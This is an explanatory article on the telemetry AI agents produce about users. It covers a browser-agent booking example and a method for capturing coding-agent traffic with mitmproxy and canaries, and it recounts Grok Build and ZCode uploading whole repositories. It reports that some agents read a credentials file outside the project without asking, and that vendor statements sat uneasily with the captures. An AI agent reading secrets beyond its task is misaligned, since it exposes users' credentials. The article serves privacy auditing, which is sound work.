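# Telemetry that AI agents generate about the people they serve

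## What an agent records about its user, and who can receive it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out for a user, such as clicking in a browser, running commands on a computer, or calling other companies' services. People use agents to write code, fill in forms, compare prices and make bookings. The company that supplies an agent is its vendor, and it often runs the model too. Two large vendors are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT.

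An agent has to handle information about its user, and doing so produces records. Telemetry is any record of a user's behaviour that comes from running an agent and reaches someone other than the user. Some telemetry is unavoidable, since a clinic cannot book an appointment for an anonymous patient. Other records help the vendor find faults, and many go to advertising companies the user has never dealt with.

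### The agent loop

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes browser agents as working in a loop. The software sends the model a description of the current page, receives an action to take, executes it, and then either stops or repeats the loop. OpenAI's *Computer use* documentation describes nearly the same loop, with a new screenshot as the description.

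Suppose a user asks an agent to find a nearby physiotherapist with an evening appointment this week and book it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation shows the form the messages would take. The software sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured call, `navigate`, with the address of a clinic's website. The software loads the page and returns a short confirmation with its address and title. The model then calls `read_page`, and the software returns the page as text, with one labelled line per element, perhaps a link "Our team" as `ref_1` and a button "Evening appointments" as `ref_2`. The model can then return `left_click` with `ref_2` as its target and, at the booking form, `type` with the text to enter. If the text version of a page omits something, such as a map drawn as an image, the model can request a screenshot.

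For a model to read a web page, the agent's software must turn the page into text or an image and send it to the model. This copy includes whatever is on the page, so for a patient signed in to a clinic's site, it could include their name and the date of their last visit as well as the opening hours. The model's choice of action must also exist as a message before the software can execute it. Each page the model reads and each action it takes therefore creates a record, whether or not anyone intends to keep it.

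The entries also accumulate during a run. In the sample loop in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the software appends each answer and each result to a list and sends the whole list at the next turn. Every later request therefore includes the first clinic's page, and the final request contains nearly the whole run. Sample code from OpenAI sends only the new results and an identifier for the previous response, which works because OpenAI still holds the earlier turns. Research agents also keep a history. *AgentTell* (2026) gives the example of WebVoyager, which retains recent screenshots and all of its thoughts and actions. A session trace is the ordered record of one run, with its prompts, actions, tool calls and results.

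### One booking and its recipients

Suppose that in the physiotherapist task the browser runs on the user's laptop and the model runs on the vendor's servers. The agent can also call two tool servers, one that searches maps and one that holds the user's calendar. A tool server is an outside service that an agent calls to search, book or look something up, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections.

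The agent checks the user's calendar for the week and finds Tuesday and Thursday evenings free. It searches a map service for physiotherapists near the user's postcode. The first clinic's website has no evening slots, but the second has one on Thursday at 18:30. The booking form requires a name, a phone number and a reason for the visit, so the agent enters "lower back pain", asks the user to confirm, and submits the form.

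| Recipient | What it receives | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, where it also runs the model | The request as typed, the calendar entries, the list of clinics, the text or screenshots of both clinics' pages, the form entries, the user's account | Browsing that the user does without the agent |
| Vendor's analytics suppliers | Events and error reports: a session began, a step failed, the software's version | The request and the pages, provided that the vendor keeps them out of the reports |
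| The two clinics' websites | Page requests with time and network address, the site's own cookies, each click that loads something; at the second clinic also the name, number and complaint | The original request, the calendar, the pages of the other clinic |
| Third-party trackers on those sites | The address of each page that carries their code, the time, the network address, their own cookie | The request, and any site without their code |
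| Tool servers | Their own calls: the search term and postcode at the map service, the dates at the calendar, plus whatever identifiers the agent attaches | The conversation, and calls to other servers |
| Network operator (home provider, café, office) | The domains contacted, when, and how much data passed | The encrypted text of pages and prompts |
| Employer, on a work account | Whatever it has arranged to log, from a count of sessions to the full conversation | Whatever its logging leaves out |

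Analytics suppliers are easy to overlook because the user never deals with them. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, connects from the user's machine to Sentry, an outside company, to log errors. This connection is separate from the one that carries the prompts.

Under the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), a tool server receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host, the application in which the agent runs. But a server can receive more than the arguments of a call. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers lists the extra fields that ChatGPT can attach: the user's language setting, a coarse location that may include city and coordinates, and anonymised identifiers for the user, the conversation and, where there is one, the organisation. The map service in the example could therefore tell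 that two searches came from the same user without learning the user's name.

*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this kind of record as a tool-call trace, an ordered list T = (c₁, …, cₙ). Each call cᵢ = (eᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) consists of the server's address eᵢ, the tool's name and documentation tᵢ, the arguments aᵢ, and the response rᵢ. In the booking, one call would be the map server's address, a place-search tool, "physiotherapist" with a postcode, and the clinics returned. The map server has only the calls addressed to it. A gateway that handles all the calls from an organisation's agents has the whole list, and can join the lists from many sessions if a persistent identity links them. A recipient can then attempt profile inference, which is inferring attributes such as health or religion from records that do not state them.

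A tool server may itself call other companies' services. The protocol's 2026 release candidate standardized the names of the fields that link these calls. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), one trace can therefore follow a tool call from the host application through the server to whatever that server calls downstream. This helps engineers find faults, but it also lets somebody hold a single record of the chain, including later calls the user knows nothing about.

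Employers' access varies the most. Anthropic lets an organisation send Claude Code's metrics and events to the organisation's own system, including a count of sessions started and an event for each prompt. This collection is separate from Anthropic's. With ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since retired, conversations appeared in a compliance log open to the employer, but individual actions such as the use of the virtual computer did not, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page. An employer would therefore have had the physiotherapist request and the agent's reply, but not the clicks in between. The office network's own logs would not have shown those clicks either, because the agent's browser ran in the cloud and the office network carried only the connection to ChatGPT.

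The trackers' row depends on the cookie. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), the draft revision of the internet standard, describes how a server sends a small piece of data that the browser stores and returns with later requests to that server. If both clinics embed code from the same advertising company, the browser fetches that code when the agent opens the first clinic's page, and the company's server replies with a cookie containing a made-up number, say 7f3a. When the agent opens the second clinic's page, the browser contacts the company again and sends 7f3a along. The company now knows that one visitor looked at two physiotherapists within a few minutes. It doesn't have the visitor's name, but it can add every other site where the browser sends the same number, and it may use this record in the auctions where advertisers bid to show that visitor an advertisement.

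Some browsers break this link with storage partitioning, which gives a third party a separate store for each website that embeds it, so the second clinic's page would produce a new number. Web Almanac's *Cookies* chapter for 2025 reports that Safari, Firefox and Brave have restricted or removed third-party cookies, while Google, after several postponements, kept them in Chrome. Whether a tracker can link the visits therefore depends a good deal on which browser the agent uses and which profile it opens. If the agent works in the user's everyday browser, the tracker adds the visits to the physiotherapists' pages to whatever history it already holds.

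### Telling the records apart

Vendors use the word "telemetry" differently, so "telemetry off" in one product may not mean the same in another. Anthropic uses it on its Claude Code page for operational metrics such as latency, reliability and usage patterns. Zed, which makes a code editor with AI features, uses it both for usage metrics and crash reports that the user can switch off, and for data that its hosted AI service must collect to work.

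Usage reporting is the narrower kind of telemetry, in which the agent's software sends its vendor events about its own operation. For the booking, a usage report might consist of a session start at 21:14, a version number, eleven tool calls and no errors, and it need not include the fact that the appointment was with a physiotherapist. Model traffic consists of the requests that send the prompt, the calendar entries and the clinics' pages to the model. Switching off usage reporting does not change model traffic, because a remote model needs that data to answer.

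The session trace overlaps with model traffic. Model traffic goes to one recipient, while a trace is a record that can be stored in several places at once. Claude Code stores its session transcripts in plain text on the user's machine for 30 days by default. A transcript becomes telemetry only when someone else receives it, for example when the user attaches it to a fault report or a backup program copies it to a company server.

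All of these can be divided into content and metadata. Content is what a message contains, such as the request, the text of the page or the words "lower back pain". Metadata is information about the message, such as its time, its size, the address it went to and the account that sent it. Metadata is often less revealing than content, but a connection to a domain with "physio" in its name discloses most of what the prompt did. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages first sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a list of unsafe sites. The check leaves out the full address and the page's contents, so it discloses less, but a clinic's hostname may be the sensitive part.

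Sending data is also distinct from what the recipient does with it afterwards. The recipient may store the data after it has served its purpose, use it to improve a model (training), or pass it on to others (sharing). Retention is how long the recipient stores the data. Claude Code, for example, sends prompts and outputs to the model provider under every plan. For individual subscribers, Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows its use in improving models and for 30 days if not, so declining training shortens storage but does not stop the data from being sent. For commercial customers, the standard period is 30 days, and Anthropic does not train on their prompts or code unless they opt in.

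OpenAI warns developers that setting `store` to false in a request does not stop all retention. While OpenAI still offered ChatGPT agent, it kept chats and screenshots until the user deleted them. Its authorised staff and service providers could open them for purposes such as investigating abuse, regardless of the user's training setting. Users can also share data themselves. Claude Code's `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and offers to open a public report on GitHub.

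### Where the browser and the model run

The table above assumed a local browser and a remote model. Other arrangements move some recipients in or out.

If the agent and its model both run on the user's machine, a vendor receives no model traffic. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) presents such a system, a browser extension in which a small language model adapts search help to the user without sending the underlying data off the device. This keeps content from the vendor, but the clinics and their trackers still receive page requests, and a clinic still needs a name for the booking.

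With a local browser and a remote model, the vendor receives the page content that the loop requires, and websites receive the network address of the machine that runs the browser. In the example that machine is the user's laptop, but it could also be the server of a developer who has built a booking service on the model. The agent can use the user's browser profile or a separate one. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* contrasts two of the company's products. An extension works in the user's everyday browser, with the pages and accounts already open there. The newer built-in browser runs on the same computer but has no access to the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords, although the user can bring over logins site by site. The separate browser seems the better fit for the physiotherapist search, because the task needs no existing account and trackers would at least not find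 the cookies they had already set in the user's everyday browser.

When the model and the browser both run remotely, the vendor holds the most data. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer and keeps its own cookies, browsing data and signed-in sessions, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The sites it visits, such as a clinic's, receive the IP address of a machine in a data centre, and the user's home network operator can see a connection to ChatGPT but not to those sites. The cookies and logins from the task stay with the vendor until they expire or the user clears them. Passwords are a partial exception. Those that the user enters in the secure sign-in form go straight to the remote browser, and OpenAI says that the model cannot read them and that ChatGPT does not store them. Developers can also rent a remote browser from a third company, which then receives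 data too, under its own data policy.

In any of these arrangements, clearing cookies does not delete what the vendor has recorded about the user. OpenAI says this about Atlas, its AI browser, where websites store cookies and ChatGPT uses "browser memories" for personalisation, with separate controls for each.

Who receives a user's data also depends on the tool servers, since an MCP server can be a local process or a remote service. A calendar server that runs on the user's laptop and reads a local file discloses nothing by itself, but the agent sends its results off the laptop if the model is remote.

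*AgBench* (2026) compares two mixed designs that pair a local agent with one in the cloud. In the first, the cloud agent directs the work and receives task files and reports from the local agent, so it may well end up with the calendar and the clinics' pages. In the second, the local agent works first and calls on the cloud agent only when it needs help, so the cloud agent receives nothing if the local agent manages the booking alone.

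## Capturing what a coding agent sends to its vendor

A coding agent reads, edits and runs code in a folder on the user's computer, while the model that directs it usually runs on a vendor's servers. A tester can check the vendor's documentation of what the agent sends by recording the traffic with an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet and decrypts what passes through. Coding agents suit this test because the tester controls both the machine they run on and the contents of the files they work on.

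*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, July 2026) reported that Grok Build 0.2.93 uploaded whole projects to its vendor, including files the agent had never opened. Grok Build is a coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The procedure below follows that analysis because the independent researcher who goes by cereblab published enough of the method for others to repeat it.

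### Why the agent has to send code

A coding agent with a remote model has to send the model the files it opens, just as a browser agent has to send the pages it reads. If a user asks why a login fails, the agent opens the file with the login code and sends the contents to the model as the result of a tool call. Encryption protects the file in transit, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

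Coding agents usually send the same file many times, because they tend to resend the whole run at every turn. Pye, in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, intercepted traffic from seven coding agents between July and September 2025 and found that most of them did this. A file opened early in a run was sent again with each of the hundred or so requests that followed. In Zed, individual requests grew from about 50 KB to more than 200 KB over a run.

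An agent may open files the user doesn't expect it to. Pye asked each agent to list the contents of a file of Amazon cloud credentials outside the project folder. Zed and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read it without asking. Claude Code read it on most runs after one confirmation. Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot refused. Once an agent has read such a file, the credentials are included in its traffic to the model.

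It is normal for captured requests to contain source code. Capturing them is worth doing because it can reveal material that leaves the machine without the agent having opened it, or that goes somewhere other than the model.

### Preparing the repository and the canaries

Programmers normally keep a project in a repository managed by Git, a program that stores the current version of every file it tracks and the earlier versions, known as the history. The tester should create a new repository, fill it with harmless code and invented secrets, and sign in to the agent with an account that holds nothing else, so that nothing valuable leaks if the agent uploads everything.

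Next come the canaries, which are unique made-up strings. Each file should have its own, so that a string found in the traffic identifies the file it came from. cereblab put values such as `CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS` in a `.env` file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys. A thorough test would put canaries in these places:

- A file that the agent will read during the task. Its canary should turn up in the model traffic, and if it does not, the capture or the search is faulty.
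- A tracked file that the tester will tell the agent not to read. If this canary leaves the machine, something other than the agent's ordinary reading sent it.
- A file that the tester commits to Git and then deletes. Its canary survives only in the history.
- A file that Git has instructions to ignore, as developers often arrange for files of secrets.

cereblab tested the first two places and made no claim about ignored files. The form of the canary also limits the conclusion. Software that removes secrets before sending may look for the known format of a particular company's keys, and these canaries did not have such a format. The test could therefore show that Grok Build sent this `.env` file without removing anything, but not that it lacked a filter altogether.

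Before the run, the tester should record the agent's version and the cryptographic hash of its program file. A user named wetlink, commenting under cereblab's analysis, could confirm from the matching hash that a second machine was running the identical program.

### Decrypting the traffic

Agents encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol browsers use for secure websites. The server proves its identity with a certificate, which the agent accepts if a certificate authority that the machine trusts has signed it. The free program mitmproxy creates its own certificate authority, and the tester makes the machine trust it. When the agent tries to reach its vendor, mitmproxy produces a certificate in the vendor's name, and the agent accepts it. *I put GitHub Copilot Behind a MITM Proxy* (Rafael, 2026) describes the result as two encrypted connections in place of one, with the proxy reading the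 plain text between them.

The tester therefore has to route the agent through the proxy and make it trust the proxy's certificate. For Claude Code, McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, sets the variables `HTTPS_PROXY`, `HTTP_PROXY` and `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` only in the terminal session that starts the agent, so other programs on the computer are unaffected. `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` works because Claude Code runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. Programs written in languages such as Rust tend to ignore it. For Grok Build, which is written in Rust, cereblab added the certificate to the Mac's login keychain and also set `SSL_CERT_FILE`.

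GitHub's *Configure network settings* warns that the creator of a custom certificate may be able to intercept all internet traffic from a computer that trusts it. A virtual machine is therefore safer for the test than an everyday laptop, and the tester should remove the certificate afterwards. The captured transcript of a Claude Code session contains the user's access token in plain text, and McCanna advises treating the file like a dump of credentials.

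Some traffic may never reach the proxy. Pye found that parts of an integrated editor, such as its extension marketplace or the agent itself, ignored the proxy settings. Pye therefore used a transparent proxy, running the agent in a restricted environment whose only route to the internet was through mitmproxy.

Tool servers can also leave gaps in a capture. Coder, which makes software for hosting development environments, notes in its documentation that GitHub's command-line agent may start tool servers that inherit the proxy setting but do not trust the proxy's certificate. Their connections are then likely to fail, which would leave the capture without calls that the agent makes in normal use. A tester who overlooks the failures may conclude that the agent makes no such calls.

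Certificate pinning blocks interception more completely. A program that pins its certificates carries a copy or fingerprint of the one it expects and rejects all others, even those the machine trusts. Grok Build did not pin its certificates, so a standard tool was enough to intercept its traffic. If an agent does pin them, the tester cannot read the contents of its traffic but can still record which hosts it contacts and how much data it sends to each, because TLS does not hide these.

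### Running the agent and reading the capture

cereblab's most useful prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." The model needs nothing from the project to comply. If project files leave during such a run, the agent's surrounding software has sent them for a purpose other than answering.

The tester should then give the agent ordinary work. Pye gave all seven agents the same tasks on a small game: explore the project, add a leaderboard that uses a database password from a settings file, commit the result, run the tests and upload the report. Before each run, Pye cleared the database, the configuration files and the caches. Using the same tasks makes the agents' byte counts roughly comparable, although the agents did not all use the same model.

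The proxy should log the host, path, response code and size of every request and save the bodies. The tester can search plain-text bodies for the canaries directly but has to unpack archives first, because compression would hide the strings.

Bytes should be counted by path as well as by host. Grok Build sent model requests to `/v1/responses` and file uploads to `/v1/storage` on the same host, so a count by host alone would have combined them. The log also has to cover hosts that do not belong to the vendor, because cereblab saw uploads go directly to Google's storage service in a test with a repository of about 3 GB.

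It makes sense to leave the proxy running after the agent has answered. During the largest test, xAI's server began refusing model requests because the free account had reached its limit, but the storage uploads continued.

### What Grok Build 0.2.93 sent

When the agent read the `.env` file, its contents appeared unaltered in a model request of about 48 KB. The same canaries were in a compressed session archive that the program had prepared for upload. In a control run with the no-reading prompt, the model requests did not contain the canary from the unread file. A tester who checked only those requests would have concluded that Grok Build sent just what it read.

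cereblab filled a repository with about 12 GB of random data, which compression cannot shrink, and started a session in it. Five model requests totaled 196,705 bytes (192 KB). Over the same period, the storage path received 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, mostly in 73 pieces of about 75 MB. The server accepted every piece.

cereblab stopped the run while the upload was still going, so it proves a transfer of at least 5.10 GiB and not of the full 12 GB. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* describes the 192 KB as what the coding task required. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because cereblab had not logged the prompt for this session. The small figure does rule out the possibility that the model had asked for the files, since 192 KB cannot contain 5 GiB of random data.

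A smaller test showed what was being uploaded, which volume alone had not. cereblab planted a canary in an existing codebase and gave the agent the no-reading prompt. The proxy recorded a 152 KB upload, which was a git bundle, a single file that packs a repository so that someone else can copy it. Running `git clone` on the captured file rebuilt the project, with 47 files and four commits of history. The rebuilt project included the canary, in the file that cereblab had told the agent not to open. A second, unrelated codebase with its own canary gave the same result.

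The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) argues that the upload ran through a storage channel separate from the model's, so the capture does not show what the model itself did, including whether it disobeyed the instruction. This seems right, and it means that telling an agent in the prompt to leave a file alone does not protect the file from other parts of the same program.

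A bundle can also contain data that has been deleted from the folder. Penligent's *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved* explains that a password committed in January and deleted in February remains in the history and so in the bundle, while a file that was never committed is left out. The Hacker News therefore advised anyone who had used the tool to replace every credential the repository had ever contained.

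Other users reported similar behaviour, on weaker evidence. Two told The Stack, for *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, that their logs appeared to show private repositories leaving their machines. A local log on wetlink's machine held 339 entries for project snapshots queued for upload, and in one session the folder queued was the user's entire home directory. Cereblab's intercepted bundles show that files arrived, whereas these log entries show only that the program prepared them.

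### The settings test, the retest and xAI's replies

Before capturing the bundle, cereblab had turned off Grok's "Improve the model" setting, but Grok still uploaded it. The configuration that xAI's server returned to the program still contained `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The setting controls whether xAI may train on a user's data, and it had no effect on whether the data was uploaded.

The uploads stopped on 13 July, soon after the findings became public. The Hacker News reports that cereblab ran the same 0.2.93 program six more times and recorded no storage uploads. The server now returned `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and the developer Peter Dedene saw the same value on another account. xAI had changed the behaviour on the server without updating the installed program. A later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code, which the company could presumably reactivate in the same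 way. Testers therefore cannot tell what an agent sends from its version number alone, and a capture is good evidence only for the day they made it.

xAI's first public statement concerned retention. It said that it never kept code from business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, and that others could run a `/privacy` command to switch off retention and delete data already uploaded. cereblab tested the command with the proxy and found that it did not block what the program sent. In the Chinese trade press, CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) relays the researcher's objection that the server's switch had stopped the uploads, not `/privacy`, and that uploading should have been off by default.

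Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". According to *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* (Gergely), he also wrote that keeping some data helped with debugging but that "your privacy settings are always respected". On 15 July xAI published the program's source code. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes the accompanying statement: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." The company added that it had turned off default retention for all users from 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept.

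The statement about the upload choice is hard to reconcile with the captured bundle, unless it refers to a different switch. According to wetlink, one such switch, the configuration-file line `disable_codebase_upload = true`, stopped the project snapshots even when the test tried to force them on. Other switches controlled the session archives, and the program's bundled configuration guide listed them. So xAI may have respected the choice of users who found those lines. But "Improve the model", the setting most people would try, left the uploads running, and cereblab found no description of them in the installation and quick-start material.

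Neither statement explains why the program collected whole repositories. Debugging is the only reason Musk offered, and Gergely doubts that a repository's history or a file of secrets would help with it. In the published code, Willison found remnants of the upload function that now return a fixed error. This is reassuring about the published code, but users who install xAI's ready-made program still need to capture its traffic to learn what it does.

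### What a capture cannot show, and how it can mislead

Intercepting traffic can't show what happens to data after it reaches the server. cereblab could show that xAI's server accepted the files and, from names in the program and its metadata, that they were going to a Google storage area for session traces. The researcher says the capture doesn't show whether xAI trained on the code. The capture also can't show whether an employee later opened a file or whether the deletion Musk promised took place. Axios lists as open questions how customers could verify the deletion, how many people were affected, and how long xAI stored their data.

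A capture can also mislead a careful tester. Before using the proxy, cereblab measured Grok Build's traffic with nettop, a macOS tool that reports network use by process. Grok's process showed under 1 MB, and cereblab wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing and that the program then deleted them locally. Cereblab retracted this because a separate process handled the uploads. Some of them also went straight to Google's addresses, so a reading restricted to xAI's host would have missed those too. An upload queue empties whether the program sends its files or discards them, so the emptying queue was not proof of successful uploads, as it had seemed to be.

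Settings left over from an earlier test can have a similar effect. wetlink first reported that Grok Build ignored two switches in its configuration file, but withdrew the claim later that day after finding that variables still set in the terminal had been overriding the file. Starting each run from a clean environment avoids this.

Counting blocked requests can also inflate estimates of how much data an agent sends. When Pye blocked the address to which Gemini CLI sends its usage reports, the usage data recorded by the proxy rose about 150-fold, probably because the program kept retrying, but none of that data left the machine. Testers who count bytes should separate requests that a server accepted from those that the proxy refused.

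Finally, an agent may encode or encrypt data before TLS encrypts it, and the proxy removes only the TLS layer. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sends its messages in Protobuf, a compact binary format, and Pye could read only fragments of some messages because they were encoded further. Not finding a canary in such a capture proves very little. The size of the traffic is still evidence, particularly if the repository contains a lot of random data. A tester can also look for files that the program prepares on disk, as cereblab did by copying Grok Build's upload queue before the queue emptied.

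### How other coding agents compare

cereblab ran a comparison with three rival products in July 2026. According to The Hacker News, neither Claude Code nor Codex sent a repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but its test with a realistic task ran into a usage limit before finishing, so for Gemini the comparison is incomplete.

In October 2026 The Stochastic Parrot repeated the no-reading test with newer versions of the same three agents, running each three times. It found no canaries from the four planted locations and no git bundle signature. The site is machine-run and lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the judge for the article, which partly concerns an Anthropic product. The test used one machine, one prompt and the default settings. The result is good evidence against a routine background upload like Grok Build's, but it doesn't show what these agents send when they have work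 to do.

For that, Pye's captures from 2025 remain the more detailed source.

| Agent and version | Captured by | What the capture contained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1.0.85 | Pye, 2025 | Model requests mostly of 200 to 300 KB with the full history; almost a thousand usage reports, 2.4 MB in total |
| Claude Code 2.1.270 | The Stochastic Parrot, October 2026 | No canary and no bundle under the no-reading prompt |
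| Codex 0.9.0 | Pye, 2025 | Requests to a single OpenAI address, with little repeated context and almost no usage reporting |
| Codex 0.147.0 | The Stochastic Parrot, October 2026 | No canary and no bundle; about 400 KB of usage metrics without file content |
| Gemini CLI 0.1.21 | Pye, 2025 | Full history, project path and file structure in the model requests; eight batches of usage reports |
| Gemini CLI 0.55.1 | The Stochastic Parrot, October 2026 | No canary and no bundle under the no-reading prompt |
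| GitHub Copilot 1.364.0 | Pye, 2025 | Full history, with the repository's name, owner and branch; usage reports to four addresses |
| Cursor 1.5.9 | Pye, 2025 | Prompts in binary form; full project files through a separate synchronisation service |
| Grok Build 0.2.93 | cereblab, July 2026 | Files that the agent read; the whole repository with its history through a storage path |

Findings like these can go out of date within a year, as happened with Codex. In 2025, Pye saw little usage data beyond a session identifier and a version number. A year later, metrics made up the only large request in the nine runs that did not go to a model. They contained the names of measurements and no file content, so the change matters less for secrecy than the size of the request suggests.

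The usage reports from Claude Code also contained no code in the example Pye printed, but they recorded each tool the agent used and how long it took, along with the account, organisation, subscription type and operating system. In McCanna's capture of version 2.1.168, such metrics went to a different recipient, the monitoring company Datadog, while the prompts and tool results went to Anthropic. A tester who relies on an old list of addresses would miss changes like this one.

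The Copilot capture fits the vendor's own account. Microsoft (2025), which owns GitHub, describes a main request that carries the prompt and workspace context, and separate requests that carry usage data. Copilot also completes code automatically, without a prompt. Pye saw it send the code around the cursor and an additional file for context as the user typed, so a canary for Copilot belongs in neighbouring files as well as the one being edited.

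Pye captured a request from Cursor 1.5.9 that contained the full text of a project file, sent through a service separate from the chat, and later requests that carried only the changes. This complicates the claim in The Hacker News that only Grok Build collected the entire workspace. Gergely presents Cursor as the careful alternative, saying that it indexes code locally, sends only numerical representations of it and stores none of the source on its servers. Pye's and Gergely's accounts can both be true if Cursor's servers discard the text after using it, but a capture cannot show whether they do. Pye did not plant a canary in a file that Cursor had no reason to open, so it is unclear whether the service covers the entire project.

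## Checking what a coding agent's privacy settings control

A traffic capture records what a coding agent sends under one set of settings. Someone who dislikes the result will usually look for a setting to change, but the setting's name may not make clear what it does, as with Grok Build's "Improve the model". To find out, a tester has to list what the setting might control, change it, and capture the traffic again.

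### Five functions of a switch

A privacy setting in a coding agent may control whether certain data leave the machine, or it may control retention, training or usage reporting. It may also control a feature that needs the data, such as a search index of the whole project that the vendor builds on its servers.

One privacy setting can control several things. Anthropic's training choice for individual Claude Code subscribers also sets how long the company keeps their data. Its rules for commercial customers differ, so a developer testing with a personal account may see much the same traffic as a colleague using their employer's account, even though quite different terms apply to the data. The tester's notes should include the account type as well as the program's version.

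A setting can also cover less than its name suggests. In September 2026 Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, announced an option under which its model platform would not retain content. According to 澎湃新闻's *AI学会偷代码？* (2026), any customer can apply for it. Customers who have it on still send all their content to the platform, which uses inputs and outputs only to answer the request. The option excludes the batch and file interfaces, which have to store data to work. Z.ai may also keep data for 30 days or more if the law requires it or the company is investigating suspected abuse.

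### Testing one setting at a time

The tester runs a fixed task with the setting on, clears the agent's stored state, changes only that setting, restarts the program and runs the same task again. Restarting matters because some programs load components only at startup. The tester then compares the logs from the two runs to see which hosts and paths received data, how many bytes the server accepted, and which canaries appeared.

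Two runs with identical settings will also differ, because the model may word its answers differently or open other files. Repeating the run several times with nothing changed will show how large these differences are, and a prompt that needs no files keeps them small. The effect of a setting that stops an upload of several gigabytes is obvious after one comparison, but detecting the effect of one that removes a few usage events may take many more runs.

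The tester should also switch the setting back at the end and capture traffic again. xAI turned off Grok Build's uploads from its own server on 13 July, so anyone who captured traffic on the 12th, changed a privacy setting and captured again on the 14th would have concluded that the setting worked. If uploads resume when the tester restores the original setting, a server-side change is a much less likely explanation for why they stopped.

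| Function | What to compare, with the setting on and off | What the comparison can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | Canaries and random data in files that the task does not need | Whether the files leave the machine |
| Usage reporting | Requests to the reporting addresses during the same task | Whether the events stop or move to another address |
| Feature | The feature itself, together with the traffic | Whether the data stop when the feature does, and whether anything else breaks |
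| Retention | The traffic, then the vendor's terms and any deletion record | Whether the setting changes what the agent sends; for storage, the tester depends on the vendor or an auditor |
| Training | The traffic, then the vendor's terms | Whether the setting changes what the agent sends; the capture gives no evidence about training |

Identical captures are expected for a training setting. They are a reason to complain only if the vendor's description led users to think their code would stay on the machine.

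### Flags that the vendor can change

A remote flag is a value, fetched from the vendor's server, that turns part of the program on or off. Vendors use flags to release a feature to some users first, or to disable a faulty one without waiting for everyone to update. They can also use flags to change behavior that a tester has just measured.

According to *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪*, a report by 林 and 郑 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Claude Code fetches a configuration from Anthropic every hour. Outside developers discovered this after Anthropic accidentally shipped about 60 MB of source maps on 31 March 2026, which let them read the program's structure. Some values in the configuration could make the program quit or skip asking the user for permission. 林 and 郑 point out that a yearly audit of such a program is out of date as soon as the auditor delivers it.

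A server can switch data collection on or off through a mechanism that doesn't look like a flag. The developer 冯若航 (Feng Ruohang) found that ZCode, Z.ai's coding agent, asked the server for upload credentials every time the user sent a prompt. The program collected the project if the server issued them, and nothing otherwise. The company could presumably have started or stopped collection for a single user between two prompts.

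Testers should therefore save the configuration that the server returned along with each capture. They can also change it with mitmproxy, which can alter a response before the program receives it. For Grok Build 0.2.93, this would mean rewriting `disable_codebase_upload` from true to false and watching for a bundle. The result would show what the installed program can do if the vendor changes the setting, but not whether the vendor will change it. Testers should use the disposable repository for this test, because a successful result sends the files.

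Some programs behave unexpectedly when they cannot fetch a flag. A blog post titled *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on* reported that Claude Code skipped `AGENTS.md`, a text file of developers' instructions for coding agents, for users who had switched off nonessential traffic. *Telemetry should not be the price of reading a local file* (claudenews, 2026) relays the explanation that reading the file depended on a remote flag, and that the program treated a flag it could not fetch as "off". The program gave no warning, so the model just seemed to ignore users' instructions. The blogger worked around the problem with a one-line `CLAUDE.md`, the program's own instruction file, that imports `AGENTS.md`.

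This is a second-hand account of one person's measurements, which claudenews had not repeated, but it is easy to check. A tester can add an instruction with a visible effect to `AGENTS.md`, such as ending every answer with a particular word, and then give the same prompt with usage reporting on and off. If the word disappears when reporting is off, the reporting switch also controls a feature.

### ZCode's encrypted snapshots

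ZCode is a desktop program that Z.ai released in July 2026, shortly after the Grok Build and Claude Code controversies made developers wary of closed agents. By mid-September it had about two million users, according to a broker's figures in *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (古月, 2026).

While freeing up disk space, a developer who writes as ferstar found a folder of more than 700 MB. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026), which he published on 18 September, reports that the folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive and a small status file. The status file named a commercial project he was working on and gave its size before encryption as about 345 MB. It labelled the archive `baseline`, meaning a full snapshot, and recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it.

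He then took the program's code apart to reconstruct the upload:

1. ZCode asks Z.ai's server for upload credentials.
2. The server returns a snapshot number, a size limit, temporary access to storage on Alibaba Cloud, and an RSA public key. RSA is a form of encryption in which anyone with the public key can lock data, and only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it.
3. ZCode compresses the project and encrypts it with a fresh one-time key. It then encrypts the one-time key with the public key.
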